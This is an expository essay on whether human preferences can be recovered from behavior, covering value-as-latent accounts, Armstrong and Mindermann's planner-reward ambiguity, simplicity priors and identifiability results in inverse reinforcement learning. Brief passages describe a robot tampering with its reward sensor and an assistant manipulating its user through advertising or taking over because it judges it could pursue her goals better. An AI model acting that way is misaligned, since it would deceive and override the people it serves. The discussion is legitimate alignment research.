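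Rewards can still differ from values, because a good model of the rewards includes other causes. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, someone enjoys a dish, learns that it is made of ant larvae and feels disgusted. On reflection, she decides that people have a built-in aversion to putting insects in their mouths. The aversion would produce disgust whatever she valued, so the disgust is weaker evidence that she dislikes the dish. Statisticians call this explaining away. If you know that the sprinkler was on last night, a wet pavement is weaker evidence of rain. Wentworth and Lorell similarly treat the rush from a drug as a disturbance of the signal. They compare it to half of a television screen suddenly turning blue, which would make the viewer suspect the television before concluding that half of the object shown had become a blue square.

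The account also gives a test for whether someone's values have changed or only her beliefs about them. Her values have changed if two valuations, one for the earlier rewards and one for the later, compress the whole record better than any single valuation. The account's examples are aging and pregnancy, which both alter a person's rewards over a long period. Someone who thinks she values power may also find that she is squeamish about stepping on other people to get it. If she would have been just as squeamish all along, her values are the same and she was wrong about them.

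One commenter objected that this treats value as if it were reward. Rats normally find very salty water unpleasant, but seek it out when their bodies are short of salt. The commenter thought it more insightful to say that the rats always value a stable internal balance than to say that they switch from disliking salt to valuing it. But the compression test can also imply that the rats' values haven't changed, if one constant value for internal balance accounts for the rewards in both states more compactly than two attitudes to salt.

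Another commenter describes a harder case, a child who grows up among peers with a puritan work ethic and comes to find dutiful work rewarding. With different parents, the same child might have come to enjoy solving puzzles. Applying the test requires comparing the competing descriptions, and the comparison isn't neutral because, as Wentworth points out, how well something compresses depends on what else one knows. A book of random numbers can't be compressed on its own, but it takes almost no space to describe to someone who owns another copy. Wentworth regards the choice of background knowledge as an open problem.

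The account could also be false. A person's rewards might not be well compressed by any consistent valuation, and Wentworth and Lorell accept that a skeptic about values would then be entirely correct. In a discussion under his essay *What Is the Alignment Problem* (2025), Wentworth says that if the account is right, most apparent changes in people's values should really be changes in their estimates of those values. People should usually find that they were wrong to think they valued something, rather than that they have stopped valuing it. He thinks this is testable in principle but hard to check, because most people don't keep track of the difference and a survey would probably measure the wrong thing.

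This account doesn't claim that observers can recover values from behavior. Its observables are reward signals, and Wentworth and Lorell say that by values they don't mean stated or revealed preferences, though they treat both as useful proxies. An outside observer sees Ruth's purchases and hears her remarks but doesn't see her rewards. Those purchases and remarks depend at best on her own estimate of her values, so a mistake in her estimate could affect all of them.

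The account also doesn't guarantee that two observers of the same rewards would agree, because compression alone doesn't make a latent redundant. Wentworth compares this to temperature. In a standard statistical model, even someone who knew the velocity of every particle in a gas would be slightly uncertain about its temperature. He accepts that the same may be true of values, and that two people with nearly the same rewards could reach different conclusions about what they value because they started from different assumptions. For example, some people are horrified by the idea of entering a machine that supplies perfect experiences, and others can't see the problem. Wentworth thinks they may have different rewards, but if they don't, no further data would settle the matter. Unlike the small uncertainty about temperature, this one could determine how someone spends her life.

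### Byrnes's objections

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who writes about motivation in the brain, agrees with much of this picture but objects to calling its central variable "values". In the discussion under *What Is the Alignment Problem*, he suggests asking someone on the street for ten everyday cases in which their desires and values differ. He expects Wentworth's definition to pick out the desires every time. Someone with an itchy nose desires to scratch it, but wouldn't normally call that one of her values. Someone who stays in bed after the alarm, and will probably miss her train, has some desire to stay there but would deny that she is acting on her values.

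Byrnes proposes that people call something a value when both the thought of it and the thought of themselves pursuing it motivate them. The pillow meets only the first condition. He adds that he would be happy if something stopped his nose from itching, but would object if something removed a wish to have children.

Wentworth replied that scratching an itch is a value, though a minor one, and that people also value satisfying their desires. He argued that his account already covers Byrnes's distinction. A brain that attributes its rewards to values will expect both something it values and the thought of pursuing it to be rewarding. If only one of them is, the brain has reason to suspect that something other than its values is affecting the rewards. Byrnes accepted that people reason this way, but he objected that the same action can appeal to someone under one description and repel them under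 another, even in ordinary decisions such as what to eat. It is then unclear what somebody trying to act on that person's values should do.

He disagrees more strongly with the treatment of drugs. In a comment under *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, he points out that some people say a drug is hijacking their reward system, while others say they love it. He thinks the difference is whether the idea of themselves taking the drug feels good or bad, which social pressure may determine. On this view, neither group has detected a faulty signal. Someone whose allergy pill makes her drowsy might at first resent the tiredness as an intrusion, and later decide that she just wants to sleep.

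Wentworth replied that the brain's model of the world includes a model of the self, so the brain can assign one value to the drug and another to being a person who takes it. This shows that the account can describe both people, but it doesn't settle which of them is right about their values. An observer would need to know that to work out what a drug user prefers.

Byrnes's most important question was how values, as Wentworth and Lorell define them, are connected to action. Something in the brain must control what a person does by scoring her options, so that she acts when an option scores high enough. If that thing is a latent in the brain's own model of the world, Byrnes asked, what distinguishes it from the other latents, and what happens if the model contains nothing suitable? He thinks the scoring system is separate from the model of the world and in a different part of the brain. A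 person's model may include a representation of the scoring system, but that representation is distinct from the system itself, just as her model's representation of her arm is distinct from her arm.

Wentworth could only guess at what distinguishes the latent. His guess was that some of the relevant structure is built into the brain in a form he doesn't yet know. He changed his mind about how values connect with action. He had believed that people's estimates of their values directly control their decisions. But people sometimes do things they know at the time go against their values, which couldn't happen if those estimates directly controlled decisions. He tentatively concluded that something else controls decisions from moment to moment. If he is right, an observer could learn a great deal from thirty of Ruth's choices about whatever controls her choices, but would need a separate argument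 to show that this is what she values.

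## The case that behavior cannot separate preferences from planning

Armstrong and Mindermann consider an observer who already knows Ruth's entire policy and how the world responds to each of her actions, and so has nothing more to learn by watching her. Even this observer can't work out what she wants, because her policy is compatible with every possible reward function.

In this setting, a policy always picks the same action in the same situation, and every reward lies between −1 and 1. A planner can be any function from reward functions to policies. The policies have no memory, but this loses little generality because a "situation" can include everything that has happened so far.

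Moving the jars in the shop wouldn't help this observer, because Ruth's policy already includes what she would do with the jars in any position and what she would say if someone asked her why. The theorem applies to the whole policy.

### Every reward function fits every policy

For any policy π and reward function R, there is a planner p for which p(R) = π. One such planner returns π whatever reward function it receives.

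Nobody believes that people have planners that ignore rewards, but these are just the easiest examples to write down. Suppose Ruth drinks one cup of coffee in the morning and one in the evening, and each can be strong or weak. That makes four possible policies, and hers is strong in the morning and weak in the evening. If every reward is either 0 or 1, there are 16 reward functions. A planner assigns one of the four policies to each reward function, so there are 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, planners. For each reward function, exactly a quarter of the planners produce Ruth's policy.

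An observer who thought all these planners equally likely would therefore give Ruth's behavior a probability of 1/4 whatever she wanted. Seeing it would leave their opinion about her preferences exactly where it started. In general, the probability of a policy given a reward function is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p),

where the sum runs over planners. It has no value until someone supplies P(p), the probability of each planner. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's principle that no description of how things are implies how they ought to be without a further assumption.

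The earlier calculation with thirty of Ruth's choices made that assumption by giving each choice a 0.8 probability of matching her preference.

The ambiguity between preferences and planning remains however many environments the observer sees. Researchers already knew of other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning, but those are either harmless or disappear when the observer sees optimal behavior in enough environments.

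### How badly an assistant could do

An assistant that doesn't know what Ruth wants might still look for a safe way to act for her. The standard measure of its shortfall is regret, the difference between the highest total reward available and the total its policy earns.

Armstrong and Mindermann take their bound on regret from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which concerns machines whose observed reward may be false. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum. The robot does badly if it stays in the shower and the shower reading is false, or if it bakes cakes instead and the cake reading is false. When any reading could be false in any way, the robot has no grounds for choosing. An assistant that knows Ruth's behavior but nothing about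 her planner is in the same position.

The proof compares a reward function R with its negative, −R. Let M be the highest total reward available under R, m the lowest, and G the total that the assistant's policy earns. The assistant's regret is then M − G. If Ruth actually wants −R, every total changes sign, so the best available total is −m, the assistant earns −G, and its regret is G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is at least half of that. If R is the reward function with the widest gap between M and m, then M − m is the largest regret any policy could have. So for every policy, some reward function makes the assistant's regret at least half of the maximum.

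For example, suppose an assistant orders ten cups of coffee for Ruth, and each is worth 1 if it is the kind she likes and −1 if it isn't. Ordering ten strong cups gives a regret of 0 if she likes strong coffee and 20 if she likes weak. Ordering five of each gives a regret of 10 either way, which is half of the maximum, and no other order has a lower worst case. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a similar example with two states, either of which might be the only one with value. No policy does better in the worst case than alternating between them, which loses half of the attainable value.

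The bound describes the worst case and doesn't imply that a large regret is likely. It holds only if every reward function remains possible. Everitt and colleagues don't find their version surprising, because allowing every kind of corruption removes any connection between the reward the machine sees and the true one. A smaller set of candidates can make hedging much more useful. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) measures how much performance an application loses when the data leave several reward functions possible, and proposes choosing whatever does best under the worst of them. For Ruth's assistant, that method would be worth using only after something had excluded most of the candidates.

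The assistant might also change Ruth's behavior. A policy includes what a person would do under manipulation, and Armstrong and Mindermann mention advertising, drugs and coercive brain surgery. Suppose an advertising campaign could make Ruth buy only decaf. She would then want decaf and be getting it on one decomposition, while on another she would still want strong coffee and the campaign would have overridden her planner. An assistant that thinks the decaf decomposition very unlikely might still run the campaign if a person who wanted decaf would be much easier to satisfy. Even an assistant that is right about what Ruth wants has a reason to take over if she makes mistakes, because it could pursue her reward function better than she does.

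### Three degenerate decompositions

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that if every reward function fits, preferring the simplest explanation won't help an observer choose among them. Their argument uses three simple but absurd decompositions, which they call degenerate. The table gives all three for Ruth's policy of drinking strong coffee in the morning and weak coffee in the evening.

| Decomposition | Morning reward (strong, weak) | Evening reward (strong, weak) | What the planner does |
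|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Follows her policy whatever the rewards are |
| Greedy | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Anti-greedy | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward |

All three decompositions produce exactly what Ruth does. In the indifferent decomposition, she wants nothing and acts as she does anyway. In the greedy one, she wants only to do whatever she does, so she can never make a mistake. In the anti-greedy one, she hates everything she does and makes the worst choice every time.

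The construction works for any policy π. The indifferent planner returns π for every reward function. The greedy decomposition uses the reward function R_π(s, a), which is 1 if π picks action a in situation s and 0 otherwise. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward gives the anti-greedy decomposition.

An assistant would act very differently depending on which of these decompositions it used. With the indifferent one, it could serve her anything. With the greedy one, it would make sure she went on as before, and with the anti-greedy one, it would bring her weak coffee in the morning and strong coffee at night.

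A friend of Ruth's would probably suggest a different explanation, for example that she likes strong coffee at any hour but wants to sleep. Another friend might say that she overestimates how much an evening cup would keep her awake, and would be happier if she drank it. Armstrong and Mindermann call a decomposition reasonable if it agrees with human judgments about rationality. Both explanations might qualify, even though the two friends disagree about whether a strong cup in the evening would be good for her.

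### Why simplicity does not exclude them

Results like the regret bound usually disappear if we assume that simpler hypotheses are more likely, a formal version of Occam's razor. Here, Kolmogorov complexity, written K, measures an object's simplicity by the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it.

Any decomposition contains a program for the policy, because anyone who has the planner and the reward function can run one on the other. The policy is therefore at most slightly more complex than any decomposition of it:

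K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a,

where a is the length of the instruction to run p on R. In the other direction, a short program can turn the policy into any of the degenerate decompositions. For the indifferent one, it attaches a reward of zero to a planner that just follows the policy. For the greedy one, it writes a reward function that checks whether an action is the one the policy picks. If these conversions take at most b bits, then

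K(degenerate decomposition) ≤ K(π) + b ≤ K(p, R) + a + b.

This holds for every decomposition (p, R), so none is more than a + b bits shorter than the degenerate ones.

The sum a + b is small only in some programming languages. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if conversions like these add at most a small constant to the complexity of a decomposition. The result follows from this definition in a few lines. They don't prove that ordinary languages are reasonable, but their argument for it is strong. For example, picking the action with the highest reward takes little more than a loop and a comparison.

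Reversing the signs leaves the behavior unchanged for reasonable decompositions too. Let −p be the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. Suppose Ruth likes strong coffee and is fairly good at getting what she likes. Her behavior would be the same if she disliked strong coffee and were just as good at getting what she dislikes. Programs for the two decompositions differ by a couple of minus signs, so their complexities are about equal.

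Other measures of complexity don't obviously help. Counting a program's running time as well as its length would penalize the greedy planner, which has to run Ruth's whole policy once for each action it considers. But the indifferent planner takes no longer than the policy, and Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a way to speed up the greedy planner by letting it read the reward function's code and notice that the code contains the policy. Limiting only the reward function's complexity still allows the indifferent decomposition, whose reward is zero, and limiting only the planner's complexity still allows the greedy one. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three decompositions, but not one that uses the indifferent decomposition in the morning and the greedy one in the evening.

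### The part that is a conjecture

A degenerate decomposition can be nearly as short as the shortest one and still be unlikely, because a simplicity prior typically halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit. If a degenerate decomposition were 20 bits longer than a reasonable one, the prior would favor the reasonable one by about a million to one, even though 20 bits is tiny compared with the complexity of a person's policy. To show that a simplicity prior favors degenerate decompositions, Armstrong and Mindermann also need reasonable ones to be longer. They conjecture that this is so, and their support is mostly qualitative.

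Their main argument is that human biases are very detailed. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable decomposition has to specify the size of such an effect in every case, because it implies how far each of a person's choices falls short of what she wants. The degenerate decompositions don't contain this detail, because the indifferent and greedy ones imply that she never falls short, and the anti-greedy one implies that she always falls short by the same amount.

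They also argue that the policy doesn't determine which of a person's choices are mistakes, because people disagree about this. Americans and Indians have given systematically different explanations of the same behavior. When Slovic and Tversky studied the Allais paradox, a problem about choosing between gambles, people disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A decomposition that matches one of these judgments would contain information about whoever made it. Finally, people have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one.

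These arguments support the claim that reasonable decompositions are complex, which few people would dispute. But the conjecture is about their complexity relative to the policy's, and a person's policy is also extremely complex. Nor does something that contains more information necessarily take longer to describe. A rule for multiplying any two numbers contains more information than a table of products up to 1,000 × 1,000, because it also covers larger numbers, but the shortest program that prints the table probably uses the rule.

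The shortest program for Ruth's policy might likewise store her preferences and her planner separately and run the planner on the preferences. The reasonable decomposition would then be about as short as any decomposition can be. The degenerate ones would contain the same program plus a few extra instructions, so simplicity would count against them. The theorems are all consistent with this.

Armstrong answers this objection by arguing that nobody has found a simple way to get from a person's policy to a map of their biases, which is evidence that none exists. This evidence is fairly weak, because nobody has a complete theory of physics either, and few people conclude that the true theory can't be the simplest one that fits.

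People may not be built as a planner attached to a reward function, which is a better reason to doubt that the reasonable decomposition is the shortest. If many parts of the brain influence action, the shortest program for a person's behavior will probably have many parts too, and someone will have to decide which count as wanting and which as planning. If Byrnes is right that a separate system in the brain scores a person's options, a two-part program is more plausible, but the scores still might not match what the person values.

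Simplicity can also favor an explanation that not everyone would accept. A man might say he cares about the poor but give little, give in public, and give to ineffective charities. One explanation is that he wants the poor to be better off and has a separate bias for each of these failings. A simpler one is that he wants people to think he cares. Some would say the simpler explanation identifies his real preference, while others would say it mistakes his biases for preferences, and his behavior is consistent with both views.

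### Whether the argument proves too much

The same reasoning seems to apply to physics, where scientists explain events by laws and initial conditions. A degenerate theory might have empty initial conditions and a single law that lists everything that happens. Another might put the whole list into the initial conditions and have a law that does nothing. Both are almost as short as the shortest theory, by the same argument as for Ruth. If that were enough to make Occam's razor fail, it would fail in physics too.

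Armstrong replies that physicists are trying to predict events, which corresponds to finding Ruth's policy rather than splitting it into preferences and planning. Similarly, *preferences as an instinctive stance* distinguishes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which treats something as a rational agent in order to predict it better, from looking for people's preferences in order to find out how to satisfy them. The most useful model for prediction needn't identify the right preferences.

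But besides making predictions, physicists want to know what would have happened if things had been different, and for this they need to separate laws from initial conditions. For example, someone might ask whether a war would have followed if a government had posted its nuclear launch codes on the internet. The law that lists everything that ever happens would imply that posting them would have changed nothing.

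The comparison shows that a near tie in complexity doesn't by itself defeat Occam's razor, but Ruth's case is harder in two ways. First, physicists can see the same laws operate on many different starting conditions. A planner is supposed to work for every reward function, but an observer sees only what Ruth's planner does with the one she has, and never sees that reward function directly. Second, reversed signs matter more in her case. Two minus signs that cancel in a physical theory leave its predictions unchanged, but an assistant takes the reward function out of the decomposition and acts on it alone, so the minus signs no longer cancel.

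### Changing the language or the score

Complexity depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a language could be rigged so that the code for the reasonable decomposition is a single "0" and the code for every other decomposition is extremely long. The complexities that two languages assign to an object differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, and there is no generally accepted definition of a reasonable language. This dependence on language weakens the result a little, but simplicity still can't identify the reasonable decomposition on its own, because anyone designing a language to favor reasonable decompositions would already need to know which ones were reasonable. Human psychology may work like such a language. It seems obvious to Ruth's friends that she likes strong coffee, but only because they start with an elaborate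 understanding of other people that nobody knows how to program.

Another response, in *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin*, is to compare the complexity of an agent's behavior with the complexity of the simplest utility function that matches it, rather than measure the length of the decomposition. The larger the difference, the better a purpose explains the behavior. A reward for doing whatever Ruth does scores badly, because describing it means describing everything she does.

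The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a more developed version to explicitly oppose Armstrong's thesis. It scores a policy against a candidate goal by taking the complexity of the least complex policy that serves the goal at least as well, then subtracting the complexity of the goal and of the beliefs the agent needs. Kosoy first thought that complexity had to include computing time and memory as well as program length, because otherwise "the best policy for this goal" would be a short description of even the most skillful behavior. She later corrected this in a second version that uses program length alone. In that version, only a policy that no program can compute gets a perfect score.

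In the version that counts time and memory, suppose specifying the goal of winning at chess takes 1,000 bits, and any program that plays as well as a certain grandmaster has a complexity of at least a million. If we ignore beliefs, the goal of winning scores 999,000. The goal of making exactly the grandmaster's moves has a complexity of about a million, so it scores about zero.

This score rules out all three degenerate decompositions. If Ruth wants nothing, every policy, including a trivial one, serves her goal equally well, so the score is about zero or less. The greedy decomposition fails for the same reason as copying the grandmaster. Under the anti-greedy decomposition, no policy serves her goal worse than her own, so a trivial policy does at least as well. The score also distinguishes a reasonable decomposition from its reversal, because a policy that is good at getting strong coffee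 is bad at avoiding it.

The score can do all this because it relies on a substantial assumption about the planner, that people are good at getting what they want. Behavior alone can't confirm this. If Ruth overestimates how much coffee affects her sleep, simply wanting weak coffee in the evening may score higher than her actual goal. We separate preferences from planning because people make mistakes, but a score that rewards success will tend to count some of those mistakes as preferences.

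A commenter also objected that different goals can have the same best policy, so a high score doesn't identify the goal. Kosoy replied that the aim was to find behavior that serves the unknown goal, which may not require identifying it. She had conjectured that if a policy scores highly enough on two goals, the best policy for either one serves the other almost as well. She later said that her formal statement of this was probably false, but that some other version might work.

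The details of the score matter too, because a related score could easily favor the contrived goal that Kosoy's complexity score excludes, which is to act exactly as the person does. The related score gives a goal more credit the more rarely a randomly chosen policy would serve it as well as the person does. Suppose a person makes ten million yes-or-no decisions over a lifetime and it takes a million bits to specify her brain. A random policy would match all her decisions with probability one in 2^10,000,000, so the goal of acting exactly like her would earn ten million bits of credit. Subtracting a million bits for the goal's own complexity would still leave nine million.

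Human behavior also may not score highly on any goal. *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* suggests that a utility function for human decisions may not be much simpler than a list of the adaptations that produce them. If so, using the score wouldn't yield a degenerate decomposition for Ruth, but it might not reveal a goal either.

Another approach limits which goals are candidates. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) gives the example of a mouse that moves left when the cheese is on the left and right when it is on the right. The researcher picks a variable the mouse might care about, such as whether it gets the cheese, then works out how the mouse would behave if it were optimizing for that variable and checks how well this predicts its actual behavior. This excludes the reward for doing whatever the mouse did, because that reward isn't about the cheese. But the researcher still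 has to propose the goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) restates the definition to say that a decision is goal-directed only with respect to some utility function.

*measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals* proposes first judging an agent's intelligence by how well it achieves things that are useful for almost any goal, such as acquiring energy, and then inferring goals from the remaining differences between equally intelligent agents. This might distinguish a machine that makes paperclips from one that makes staples. The method is harder to apply to people, because a change in what someone wants can also change how capable she appears. A very impatient person, for example, would neglect the things that are useful for most goals and so seem less intelligent.

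### Beliefs and learning

A planner also includes a person's beliefs about the world, which the observer doesn't know either. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents a theorem by Richens and Everitt showing that, for a certain class of agents, an observer who knows what the agent wants can recover its model of the world from its behavior under many changes to the environment. If a doctor wants only for her patients to recover, the point at which she switches from one treatment to another reveals how effective she thinks each one is. The theorem requires the observer to know the agent's utility, but Ruth's observer doesn't know hers. Ruth might drink weak coffee in the evening because she mildly wants to sleep and strongly believes that coffee prevents it, or because she strongly wants to sleep but only weakly believes that coffee prevents it.

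Uncertainty about an agent's beliefs can matter even to someone who only wants to predict what it will do. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how much uncertainty about an agent's model of the world remains after observing its behavior, and which actions the agent might therefore take when conditions change. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer doesn't have this problem, because that observer already knows what Ruth would do in every situation. Real observers have it in addition to the problem of separating preferences from planning.

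People's planners also change as they learn. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider an observer watching someone who acts badly at first and improves with practice. They study two assumptions about the learner: that she has no regret in the long run (her average shortfall from the best fixed strategy shrinks to zero), or that her choices approach a rule under which better actions are more likely. For each assumption, they prove guarantees for some methods of inferring the reward function and show that other guarantees are impossible. The learner can start out far from rational, but the observer has to assume that the changes in her behavior are improvements. If Ruth switched from strong coffee to weak over a year, an observer who made that assumption would conclude that she had learned what suits her. Without it, the observer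 could equally conclude that she had picked up a bad habit.

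## The case that preferences can be recovered once a decision rule is assumed

Economists and machine learning researchers who infer preferences from behavior usually accept that they have to assume a planner, which is a rule for how people choose. They treat the rule as correct and work out what the behavior implies about the reward function. The answer depends heavily on the rule, and perfect choices reveal less about the reward function than noisy ones.

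### If people choose perfectly

Suppose Ruth always does whatever earns her the most reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less: a reward one step in the future counts γ times as much as the same reward now. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterizes all the reward functions that fit such behavior. In the version where rewards depend only on the situation, a policy π is optimal for the reward function R exactly when, for every action a,

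(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here P_a contains the probabilities of moving from each situation to each other one if she takes action a, and P_π contains the same probabilities for the actions she actually takes. (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is her expected total discounted reward from each situation onward. The condition is therefore that no change of action would increase this expected reward.

A constant reward function, such as zero everywhere, makes every policy optimal, because someone who is indifferent to everything can't choose badly. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell's solution was to pick a reward function under which the observed behavior beats every alternative by a margin. The researcher is therefore excluding indifference by assumption.

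Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate two sources of ambiguity. The first is the choice of scale and zero point, which is harmless, so they treat rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) as the same. The second is that the person may not have faced the choices that would distinguish two candidate reward functions. An experimenter can remove the second by changing the environment, and needs only a few experiments if any environment is allowed.

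An example with gambles shows why a few choices are enough. Suppose Ruth's favorite drink has a reward of 1 and her least favorite a reward of 0, and we want to know her reward for tea. We offer her either tea or a coin toss between the other two. If she takes the tea, its reward is at least 1/2, and we next offer a gamble with a 3/4 chance of her favorite. Each choice halves the remaining range, so seven choices are enough to find the reward to within 0.01.

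Even unlimited experiments can't exclude the constant reward function, and Amin and Singh allow an algorithm to give any answer about a person who is truly indifferent. They also assume perfect choice. If Ruth made one mistake in the series of gambles, the search would continue in the wrong half of the range and never return to the correct half.

### The noisy-choice rule

A more common assumption is that people usually choose what is better for them, and that they make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In its standard form, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its reward divided by a noise level λ:

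P(a) = exp(R(a)/λ) / Σ exp(R(b)/λ),

where the sum runs over all the options. Researchers call this rule Boltzmann rationality or softmax. When λ is close to zero, the person nearly always picks the best option, and when λ is very large she picks almost at random.

Suppose Ruth chooses strong coffee over weak 88% of the time. Dividing one probability by the other and taking the natural logarithm gives

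R(strong) − R(weak) = λ ln(0.88/0.12) ≈ 2λ,

so the gap between the two rewards is about two noise units. Indifference is no longer a possible explanation, because an indifferent person would choose each coffee half the time.

The noise also reveals how strong Ruth's preferences are relative to each other. If she chooses weak coffee over tea 73% of the time, that gap is about one noise unit, half the gap between strong and weak coffee. If she never made mistakes, her choices would reveal only the order of the three drinks. The rule can be tested, because it predicts that she will choose strong coffee over tea about 95% of the time. But passing the test wouldn't exclude the reversed decomposition, in which she dislikes strong coffee.

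Systematic mistakes can be informative too, if the observer knows what they are. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person near a dangerous hole, with rewards of different sizes in two directions. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so her choice reveals nothing about the rewards. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward.

The percentages don't determine the noise level. A gap of 2 with a noise level of 1 produces the same percentages as a gap of 20 with a noise level of 10, so a strong preference with a lot of noise can look the same as a weak preference with little. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, lists this among the basic limits on what can be identified from behavior.

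The problem is harmless for one person whose noise level never changes, because it only affects the units of her rewards. It matters when we compare people. If Ruth chooses strong coffee 88% of the time and her husband chooses weak coffee 88% of the time, we can't tell from their choices who would mind more if the other made the pot. Comparing one person on two occasions is just as hard. If Ruth chose strong coffee only 62% of the time when she was tired, her preference might have shrunk to a quarter of its size, or her noise level might have quadrupled.

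### Rewards now and rewards later

If Ruth walks across town to a coffee shop, she may like the coffee or the walk. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) examines when an observer can tell which. The paper assumes that a person maximizes her total discounted reward plus a bonus for varying her actions, equal to λ times the entropy of each choice (in natural logarithms). This gives the noisy-choice rule again, except that the exponential now contains the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the situation that follows.

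The observer knows the policy π, the discount factor, the noise level and the probability T(s′|s, a) that action a in situation s leads to situation s′. For any function v that assigns a value to each situation, Cao and colleagues prove that exactly one reward function produces both that policy and those values:

R(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′) + v(s).

Since v can be anything, the behavior leaves one number undetermined for each situation. Counting gives the same result. With n situations and k actions, a reward function has nk numbers, but a policy supplies only n(k − 1), because the probabilities in each situation add up to one. Magnac and Thesmar had already published a similar theorem in economics in 2002.

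An example with invented numbers shows how a second environment helps. Let the noise level be 1 and the discount factor 0.9. Ruth can stay at home, which gives her no reward now or later, or walk to the shop, where she gets coffee one step later. Suppose she dislikes the walk (reward −1) and likes the coffee (reward 4). Going to the shop is worth −1 + 0.9 × 4 = 2.6, and she goes 93% of the time. But she would go just as often if she were indifferent to coffee (reward 0) and enjoyed the walk (reward 2.6).

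Now suppose the shop runs out of coffee half the time, and Ruth knows this. If she wants the coffee, the trip is worth only −1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.8, and she goes 69% of the time. If she wants the walk, she still goes 93% of the time. A change in her patience could also distinguish the two explanations, because it would change the weight of the coffee but not of the walk.

Cao and colleagues prove the general version. If two people share a reward function but have different discount factors, or act in sufficiently different environments, their policies together determine the reward function up to a constant, provided some reward function fits both. "Sufficiently different" means that the two sets of equations for R never agree when the values vary from situation to situation.

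Extra environments help here, though they didn't help Armstrong and Mindermann's observer, because this observer assumes that the planner stays fixed. If Ruth only wants the walk, but chooses 3.25 times as noisily when the shop is unreliable, she also goes 69% of the time. An observer who wrongly assumed a constant noise level would conclude that she wants coffee.

### Which environments are different enough

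Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) show how to check the condition in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They put the transition probabilities and discount factors of both environments into one matrix and compute its rank, the number of independent constraints it imposes. With n situations, there are 2n unknown values, one for each situation in each environment. The reward function is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2n − 1.

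Two discount factors in the same environment are therefore enough only if the person's actions make enough difference to where she ends up. Under the same condition, one person's behavior in one environment is enough to identify her reward if it depends only on her situation and not on what she does there.

Rolland and colleagues also prove that some rewards remain hidden however many people and environments the observer sees. If something, such as the weather, changes regardless of what the person does, no set of choices can identify the full reward function. Ruth might enjoy everything more on sunny days, but since she can't make the sun come out, none of her choices in these environments would reflect it. This does no harm while the weather stays beyond anyone's control, but it would matter to an assistant deciding whether to suggest that she move somewhere sunnier.

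A time limit can partly replace a second environment. Cao and colleagues describe and extend a 2021 result by Kim and colleagues about people who act for a fixed number of steps with rewards that don't change over time. Early choices reflect their later consequences, while choices near the end mostly reflect immediate rewards. Comparing the two can identify the reward function up to a constant.

When each action has only one possible outcome, a person's preferences can be recovered if, given enough time, she can reach every situation from her starting point and can also stay where she is. Instead of being able to stay, she can have two round trips from the start whose lengths have no common factor, such as two steps and three. Some such condition is necessary. Suppose Ruth had to alternate between a day at home and a day in town. Adding the same amount to the reward of every town day would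 never change her behavior, so an observer couldn't find out how much she liked being in town. If she could sometimes stay at home for an extra day, an observer could start to learn this from her choices.

Another way to reduce the ambiguity is to restrict the reward function in advance. Economists often fix the reward of one action in every situation, as in the example, where staying at home has a reward of zero. Rolland and colleagues consider rewards that are weighted sums of a few chosen features, such as the strength and price of coffee, and find that fewer features make identification easier. These restrictions are further assumptions about what the person wants. Fixing the reward for staying at home at zero assumes that Ruth enjoys being at home equally in all weathers.

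### What each kind of data leaves open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, catalogue the changes to a reward function that different kinds of data can't detect, even in unlimited amounts. Their rewards can depend on an action's outcome s′ as well as on the situation and the action. One undetectable change is potential shaping,

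R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ is any function of the situation. It pays the person for entering a situation and takes the same amount back, allowing for discounting, when she leaves. Another is redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. The table covers several of their cases, assuming a known noise level wherever choices are noisy.

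| What the observer sees | Changes that remain undetectable |
|---|---|
| Optimal actions | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal |
| Noisy actions | Potential shaping and redistribution |
| Error-free choices between gambles over whole courses of events | Rescaling, and potential shaping with the same Φ at every starting point |
| Noisy choices between whole courses of events | Potential shaping with the same Φ at every starting point |
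| Noisy choices between any two stretches of events, however short | None |

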